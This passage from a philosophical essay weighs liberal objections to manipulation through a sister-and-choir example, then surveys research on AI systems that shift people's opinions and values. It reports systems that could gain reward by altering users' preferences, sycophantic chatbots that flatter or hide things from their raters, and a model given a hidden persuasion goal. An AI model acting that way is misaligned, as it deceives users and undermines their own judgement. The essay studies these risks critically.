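Ruth's case lets us separate objections that were combined in earlier cases. The table shows whether each objection depends on coercion, whether it depends on the state, and whether it still applies when the manipulator is right about what is good.

| Objection | Needs coercion? | Needs a state? | Holds if the manipulator is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
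| People know their own lives best | No | No | No |
| Individuality | No | No | Yes, but other benefits may outweigh it |
| Personal sovereignty | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Endorsement | No | No | Only with a condition on how endorsement arises |
| Equal status | No | Yes, in Quong's version | Yes |
| Ethical independence | No, but it needs public power | Yes | Yes |

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Sunstein bases the central objection to manipulation on Mill's claim that people know their own interests. He adds that manipulated choices may serve the manipulator instead of the chooser. Neither point is a strong objection to a devoted sister like Ruth, and both fail if she has judged correctly. But manipulators who change values are less likely to discover their mistakes. Nora complains when officials force her into a choir that is bad for her, but if Ruth had wrongly preferred some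 dismal hobby and made Nora love it, Nora would have thanked her. Mill's argument therefore gives people more reason to distrust their own judgement when they manipulate than when they coerce.

Mill thought individuality comes from using one's own judgement. Sarah Buss points out that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and she doubts that it takes away their autonomy. Nora did decide to join the choir, but Ruth had arranged much of what Nora based her decision on, so Nora's judgement played a smaller part than she supposed. That is a real loss even if the choir is excellent, though it need not be a large one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a course that leaves her better at thinking for herself. Mill's argument would seem to support what that teacher does.

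Feinberg developed his theory of personal sovereignty for the criminal law, so it is not obvious how far it applies elsewhere. He placed manipulation between coercive pressure and persuasion on a spectrum of force, and thought that somewhere around manipulation or persuasion, forcing people to act becomes merely getting them to act. The comparison with national sovereignty does not settle this either. A country that covertly swings its neighbour's election seems to violate the neighbour's sovereignty even without military force, while one that openly broadcasts its opinions across the border does not.

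Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, only when it infringes some other right. Ruth has not hit, robbed or threatened Nora, so Feinberg's followers would have to say which right she infringed. The natural candidate is a right against interference with one's mind, but they would need a reason to believe in it other than their wish to condemn Ruth. If they have no such reason, sovereignty protects Nora's decisions but not her desires. If they do, the objection applies to anyone who does what Ruth did, however good the choir is.

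The endorsement objection concerns what benefits Nora, so it applies whether the influence comes from a minister or a sister. With a condition like the one drawn from Renzo, it can also apply to a manipulator who is right about singing. It then counts against the telephone calls but not the recordings. On the additive view, even the calls may have done Nora good, because she would gain from singing whether or not her endorsement was sound.

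Quong's argument about equal status is harder to apply to every manipulator. Ruth has made the kind of negative judgement about Nora that he thinks paternalists make. But such judgements are often harmless between private people, as in his example of the woman who bribes her boyfriend to finish a paper. On his view, they become objectionable when citizens act on them through the state. Some manipulators also make no such judgement. A salesman may think his customers perfectly competent and manipulate them because it is quicker than arguing.

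A Kantian version of the complaint applies even when the manipulator is not a state. Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason serves them as well as a good one if it works. Renzo applies the idea to benevolent manipulators. Even if Ruth cares only about Nora's happiness, he would say that she imposes her own end on Nora, because she does not leave Nora free to decide whether and how to pursue that happiness. This plausibly explains why Nora might feel insulted if she found out, but it rests on a general view about how to treat people, which liberals cannot derive from Quong's theory of citizenship.

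The objection from ethical independence depends most clearly on the agent being the state. Dworkin aimed the right at political majorities and accepted the influence of millions of private decisions, such as Ruth's. Ruth's critics could appeal to the principle behind the right, that Nora has a special responsibility for making her own life succeed. But they would have to explain when private influence takes that responsibility away, since Dworkin did not think enthusiasm and example do so.

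### A parent, a spouse, an advertiser and a preacher

Parents shape values more than anyone else does, and they don't violate a small child's sovereignty in Feinberg's sense, because she has none. Matthew Clayton, one of Dworkin's critics on the challenge model, nevertheless thinks that parents' belief in a disputed way of life does not justify raising their children in it. He thinks parents may serve a child meat to give her a balanced diet, but not to make her a carnivore. He compares the child to a patient in a coma. A surgeon should not reshape the patient's nose without consent, and he thinks parents should likewise wait until the child can decide about religion for herself.

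Hohl (2025) replies in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children* that children, unlike patients in a coma, are already forming values and arguing about them. She distinguishes trying to influence a child's values from trying to control them. To influence without controlling, parents must encourage questions, tell the truth, show respect for other views, and neither punish disagreement nor demand outward loyalty. They must also let in influences they do not control, since a young child depends on them so heavily that even gentle persuasion may leave little room for dissent.

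Her conditions rule out conditioning, so a mother who used Ruth's telephone trick on her daughter would fail them even if the choir were good. They also show that the benefit-based objections do not forbid influence merely because it is deliberate. A child who has heard her parents' reasons, and other people's, can later endorse the same values for reasons of her own.

Spouses know each other well, which weakens Mill's objection, but manipulation between them is also a greater betrayal. Noggle thinks friendship and love rest on an implicit agreement not to manipulate each other, which strangers have not made. His example of a breach is a man who sulks to get his choice of restaurant when he knows it is his partner's turn. Buss is more tolerant and thinks courtship often involves manipulation and may even require it. In another of the Encyclopedia's cases, a woman has decided to leave an abusive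 partner, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend serves the woman's own considered choice, just as the wife in Hurka's example serves her husband's when she tricks him into reading philosophy. An honest way of helping would still have been better. A husband who secretly changed what his wife cared about would not even have the excuse that he was serving her own ends.

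An advertiser has neither the parent's responsibility nor the spouse's knowledge. He is paid to sell, so if his product improves someone's life, that is partly luck. Mill's objection is therefore at its strongest here, while Quong's hardly applies, because the advertiser is not trying to benefit anyone. But critics may exaggerate his power. Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence that advertising influences consumers much less than they suppose. A contributor to the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026), who follows Gibert, argues that bypassing people's reasoning is not always wrong, at least where they have adequate defences against it. Adults have some defence against posters because they have had plenty of practice at ignoring them. Zaire's case is more worrying because the advertisements reached her just when she was open to doubt,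 and her expertise did not protect her.

Preachers are the people Locke and Mill most wanted to leave free. A preacher might describe hell so vividly that half the congregation repents. If he believes in hell, Noggle would not call him a manipulator, because the preacher thinks terror suits the situation. Klenk would ask why he chose the description. He may have wanted his listeners to grasp what he takes to be their strongest reason to repent, or he may have wanted to keep them coming to church and noticed that fear has that effect. The congregation might be equally frightened in either case, and the converts' faith would be open to the same doubt. Locke thought worship worthless without inward assent, and assent that rests on fear alone looks more like a wish to escape punishment than a belief that the worship is good. A magistrate would still have no grounds to silence the preacher, because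 it is not a crime to lead people to faith in a poor way.

### Values that nobody chose

One objection applies to all these verdicts. Nobody chooses the influences that first form her values. Nora's parents, her neighbours and the arcade's owner all helped to make her someone who enjoyed the machines, and she never agreed to any of it. Ruth was one more influence. If the earlier influences did not invalidate Nora's endorsement of gambling, it seems arbitrary to say that Ruth's invalidated her endorsement of singing.

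The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with an example. Passengers on a crowded underground train cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not permit a man on his way to a job interview to deliberately bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. Likewise, Nora was bound to pick up values from somewhere, but that does not give Ruth permission to plant them. This is a good reply about what Ruth may do, but it does not show that values planted on purpose are worth less to Nora than values she picked up by accident.

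Some philosophers use two cases that Alfred Mele devised to test when people are responsible for what they do. Chuck enjoys killing people, and he deliberately hardened himself until he was wholehearted about cruelty. Sally was kind until manipulators gave her values like Chuck's overnight. Most people hold Chuck responsible for acting on his values but hesitate to blame Sally. One explanation is that another agent interfered with her. De Marco and Cyr's *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes the standard difficulty for this view, which is a variation in which natural forces bring about the same change. If a bolt of lightning had altered Sally's values, she would seem no more responsible than before, even though nobody had manipulated her.

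The main rival explanation is that the change bypassed Sally's capacities for controlling what she values. This explanation applies equally to the manipulators and the lightning, and it does not require people to have created their values from nothing. Chuck's character also had causes he never chose, but he had some part in shaping it. If the same holds for endorsement, liberals can admit that every value has outside causes and still ask whether Nora had a chance to consider a new one and reject it. She could have listened to the recordings and disliked them, but she had no such chance with the unease that Ruth attached to the machines, because she did not know where it came from. If a run of unlucky coincidences had produced the same unease, her endorsement would have been just as doubtful, but she would have had nobody to blame.

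Some philosophers would reject even this distinction, because they think that if the laws of nature settle everything people do, everyone is in Sally's position. But if we accepted that argument, we would have as much reason to excuse robbers as to discredit people's values. Liberals do not have to answer it before they object to either coercion or manipulation.

Hohl has a different reply, which does not require examining each influence separately. She concedes that children who hear from many people still rely on others for their values, so their values may never be fully their own, but such children are much less likely to adopt one person's views without question. The same is true of adults. Nora heard from Ruth, but also from the regulars at the arcade, its owner's advertisements and colleagues who could not stand choirs, and any of them might have changed her mind back. If Ruth had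 also chosen Nora's friends, her news and the music on her radio, Nora would have had little to compare with Ruth's opinion, even if everything she heard was true.

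## AI systems that change what people value, 2019 to 2026

Ruth set out to change what Nora wanted. An AI system could change Nora's tastes without anyone planning it, if doing so raised the score that its developers trained it to maximise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences will tend to make those preferences easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, sets out a formal version of the problem.

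### Scoring a system by preferences it can change

Developers usually describe what they want from a system with a reward function. In the standard model, R(s, a, s′) is the numerical reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′, and the system learns to act in whatever way earns the highest total. The function stays fixed, so the model treats people's preferences as fixed too. Carroll and colleagues instead use R(s, a, s′; θ), where θ is the person's state of mind, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. Since the system's actions can change θ, someone has to decide which θ to use when calculating the reward.

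Suppose an assistant suggests what Nora reads, listens to and does in the evenings, and its developers score it over three years. Nora is a gambler who would rate a year at the gambling machines 5 and a year in the choir 0. If she became a singer, she would rate the machines 1 and the choir 8. The assistant could leave her alone. It could spend the first year changing her tastes while she keeps gambling, so that she enjoys the choir from the second year. Or it could talk her into joining the choir at once, in which case she would dislike the first year but be a singer from then on.

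| What the assistant does | Total by her original preferences | Total by her preferences in each year | Total by her final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| Changes her tastes, then suggests the choir | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 8 + 8 = 21 | 1 + 8 + 8 = 17 |
| Talks her into the choir at once | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 8 + 8 = 16 | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 |

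Her original preferences favour leaving her alone, and her preferences in each year favour changing her tastes first. Her final preferences favour pushing her into the choir at once, because by the end she thinks the miserable first year was worthwhile.

These numbers are ratings Nora would give, and they don't depend on singing being better than gambling. If the alternative were a worthless phone game that she came to rate at 8, the assistant would have just as much reason to get her hooked on it. Carroll and colleagues use the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy video −100, but once he believes in conspiracies he rates each one 100. A system that adds up the ratings he gives at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. The same numbers could describe a case in which the influence looked desirable,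 so the mathematics alone can't settle which changes are acceptable.

The three columns match three of the rules for deciding which of Nora's judgements counts after a coerced conversion. Philosophers debated those rules as ways to assess a life, but a developer who picks one also sets an objective for a machine. An official who conscripts Nora has to hope that she will come to approve, whereas a system scored on her final preferences does best by making sure that she does. The score is the same whether she has learned to hear the alto line or somebody has worn her down. A developer would have to add Ronald Dworkin's requirement that endorsement be genuine as a separate condition, and philosophers have not agreed on a test for it that a developer could use.

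Carroll and colleagues think existing methods already resemble two of the columns, though the comparison is somewhat simplified. A recommender system that learns from clicks roughly maximises people's ratings at each moment. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of replies they have already read, which is closer to using final preferences. A chatbot can therefore score well by flattering its judges or hiding things from them.

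Using the original preferences also has problems, although it might seem the liberal choice. A therapy chatbot that served only the preferences its client arrived with would encourage his unhealthy habits of thought even if he was about to question them. Using the original preferences can also push people into lives they hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he will detest the life once he has it. A system that follows his original ambition will make him a poet and then keep him in that life.

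Making the system consider only short-term results doesn't reliably help either. It rules out slow campaigns like Ruth's, but it also makes the system ignore the trust that is eventually lost through quick ways of getting attention, such as clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows influence people would object to or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious lets the system act only if the person would consider the result at least as good as the system doing nothing, whichever state of mind they could reach. The gambling Nora would veto both plans for the choir, since they give her 5 and 0 instead of 15. This protects her about as well as Feinberg's personal sovereignty would, but it also gives a veto to the people she might become. If Nora asked for help joining a choir, Feinberg would let her decide, but the assistant might have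 to refuse because she could one day go back to preferring the machines.

### Opinions and choices

Most experiments on AI influence have measured opinions, which are much easier to measure than values. An early example is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), for which Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to take one side, and both their posts and their later survey answers leaned toward that side.

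A larger test in 2026 had similar results. According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, biased autocomplete suggestions moved writers' attitudes towards the AI's position in two experiments with 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Most participants did not notice the influence, and warning them about it made no difference. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests this happens because people writing with such an assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and developing the ones on the screen.

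Chatbots can also change opinions by arguing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

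In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters. The AI was more persuasive by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped to choose the issues and had been paid for about eight hours' research. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, so it seems to have come from the number of claims the AI made. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false.

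Changing someone's opinion of a policy is very different from changing how she spends her time, so some experiments have measured choices. In the same research, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour, so the large effects on opinion are a poor guide to what people will do.

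Maier, Wong and colleagues got a different result in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026). Participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. They considered the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ. Perhaps the results differed from the earlier study's because Maier's chatbots were there to advise, while the other team had told theirs to raise money.

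### Moral judgements and values

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the subject of endorsement, but the study measured judgements about particular cases rather than values. Fifty-three people rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. The average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for a stricter view, and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for a more lenient one. People found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

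The sample is small, and the chatbot almost always moved ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this drift as the explanation. Their control ratings stayed stable, but that does little to rule it out, because those ratings averaged close to the middle from the start.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values with a standard questionnaire about what matters to people in general. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to help them think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. The people who talked with a model gave more weight than the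 readers did to personal interests, especially their own success, relative to tradition and other people. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale.

How long such changes last matters more for endorsement than how large they are at first.

| Research | What it measured | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Political opinions | 36 to 42% of the effect after a month |
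| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Political opinions | 1.9 of 12.9 points after five to ten months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Donations | No detectable effect after about four and a half months |
| Teng and colleagues | Judgements of set moral cases | Still present after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | Close to zero by the next task |

None of these experiments shows an AI system giving anyone lasting new values. They don't rule it out either, because nearly all of them tested one or two short conversations, while many people now talk to the same assistant for months. Small shifts might accumulate over that time, or other influences in a person's life might cancel them out.

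### Flattery, dependence and real conversations

A system can also affect people's judgement by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a franker one. Those given the flattering one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They also trusted the chatbot more. Such flattery is common. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

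These are judgements and intentions after a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a longer test, in which people talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging system every other day for three weeks. How people feel about dealing with others, the subject of its title, is closer to something they live by than an opinion about the death penalty is. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their ratings of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20, while their good and bad feelings about AI both faded. The study had no comparison group, so the cause of these changes is unknown.

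Carroll's question about whose preferences to use comes up in practice. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports that people chose a model's original answers over those of a retrained version when they gave only their immediate preference, but showed no clear preference when asked to take self-discovery into account.

The largest body of evidence comes from ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues from Anthropic and academia used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to make value judgements that are not authentically hers, or get her to act against her values. Severe potential for each of these effects appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships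 and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent.

In the conversations that could distort users' value judgements, users nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions like "am I wrong", and the AI told them that a partner was toxic or that they should leave. Users also rated these conversations favourably more often than average. This isn't paternalism, because nobody is overruling the users. But Mill's argument about individuality still applies, because people who hand over such questions get less practice in answering them.

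Sharma and colleagues found that some people regretted sending messages the AI had written, and a recurring complaint was "it wasn't me". They found no case in which someone's value judgement had actually been distorted. But they could detect such a case only if the person expressed regret in the same conversation, and a person whose values have changed may have nothing to regret. Their method would have missed Nora, who is grateful for the choir and has never heard of Ruth's campaign.

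### What differs from a human influencer

When Ruth is wrong, she is wrong about one sister, but a slight bias in a widely used assistant affects everyone who uses it. With so many users, even rare failures become numerous. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's picture of reality. Mill wanted many experiments in living partly so that people could learn from one another's mistakes, which is harder if they all take advice from the same source. The three companies' models in Rahman's experiment moved people's priorities in nearly the same direction, but the participants' values and advice did not become detectably more alike.

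Tailoring political arguments to the individual matters less than many people fear. In the 2025 experiments, it added only 0.43 points. But those models had little more than a few demographic facts and the person's explanation of her view. An assistant that had read Nora's messages for ten years might choose the right time to ring, as Ruth does. That would weaken Mill's claim that outsiders know too little about a person to run her life, though not his claim that they care too little.

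Unlike a relative giving advice, the company behind an AI assistant earns money when people come back. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to curb flattery because it keeps people using their products. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions their models will defend.

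Dworkin's right to ethical independence and Quong's complaint about equal status would apply if a government required AI assistants to promote choirs, but not if a company chose to have its assistant do so. However, Dworkin accepted the influence of millions of private decisions, which is different from the influence of a few companies that advise most of the population.

### Whether manipulation needs an intention

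Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately bypassing someone's capacity to reason. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, money and health. Some versions had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, and others had only the goal. The model could change what people believed and did, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded.

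The researchers in that experiment intended to influence people, but nobody did in Rahman's, where the instructions ruled out steering and people's priorities changed anyway. If manipulation requires intent, those people were not manipulated, and neither is someone whose tastes change because of a recommender system optimized for clicks. The information scientist Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete research, called autocomplete's effect "the subtlest of manipulations", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Under a definition that requires intent, that would be true only if somebody had chosen the bias.

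Klenk's account, on which manipulators don't care whether their method reveals any reasons, suggests a way to relax the requirement of intent. Training on ratings or clicks reinforces responses that earn them, whether by giving people good reasons or by soothing them. This could count as indifference to reasons even though the training process has no attitudes. One can then call the resulting influence manipulative without deciding whether a language model has intentions. Blame is a separate matter, and would fall on developers who knew of the effect and did nothing about it.

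The answer matters less for endorsement. If an assistant made Nora dislike the machines by interrupting her whenever she played, her distaste would be equally doubtful whether the interruptions came from an accident of training or from a plan like Ruth's.

### Rules and developers' principles

As Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Intention is not required, because the article also covers techniques that distort someone's behaviour without having that objective. But the harm requirement means that the article would hardly ever apply to a case like Nora's. An assistant that secretly made her love singing would have done her no significant harm, and she would not complain.

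Akbulut and colleagues argue for a wider standard, which counts the harm manipulation does by subverting someone's reasoning, even when the result is good or the attempt fails. They call this "process harm". Their position is close to the liberal view that Ruth wronged Nora whether or not the choir was good for her. The standard also suits developers, who can observe how a model behaves before they release it, but not yet how it will affect people.

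In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users in pursuit of the models' own agenda. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and to accept only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. The last requirement raises Wilkinson's dilemma about whether to consult the person's actual opinion or a better-informed one. Developers must also train models to follow such principles. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the scoring models used in Anthropic's training on 360 prompts designed to elicit responses that take over people's judgement, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage such responses.

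*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the more radical proposal that AI systems should stop targeting preferences and instead follow standards appropriate to their social roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake. This avoids having to choose between Nora's earlier and later preferences. Under such standards, a singing teacher may try to change a pupil's taste in music, because that is part of what the pupil came for, but an assistant that Nora uses to look up bus times should not try to change hers.

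Under the proposal, the difficulty arises in the negotiation instead. If most people thought gambling was a waste of time, they might agree that a good assistant should discourage it, and Nora would then face the kind of majority Mill distrusted. Liberals could accept norms that protect people's ability to judge for themselves and reject norms that favour particular ways of living, much as Wall distinguishes two kinds of perfectionist policy.

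### Systems that refuse to influence anyone

A good system can influence what people value. Carroll and colleagues observe that influence is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. It may also be unavoidable, since Rahman's models were instructed to stay neutral and still had to choose which considerations to raise.

A system that only reflected people's views back to them would not be neutral either. In Cheng's experiment, the flattering chatbot accepted people's side of the story and left them less willing to make up with somebody they had quarrelled with. The franker chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view more often, which also influences people, but by giving them something relevant to think about.

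Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover her values for herself, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgements for hers, however kindly meant, risks disempowering her. Kymlicka would agree, but would add that people discover values partly by hearing that they may be wrong. Sharma and colleagues don't object to deference in itself, and they note that someone in acute danger needs help more than clarity about her values.

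Suppose Nora gets home from the arcade and asks her assistant whether there is a better way to spend her evenings. If it replied that only she could decide, it would respect her independence but not help her. It could instead tell her what people get out of choirs and chess clubs, say which it would suggest and why, and say no more. Mill allowed Nora's neighbours to give such advice even without being asked. If the assistant then secretly added choral music to her playlists, it would be doing what Ruth did.
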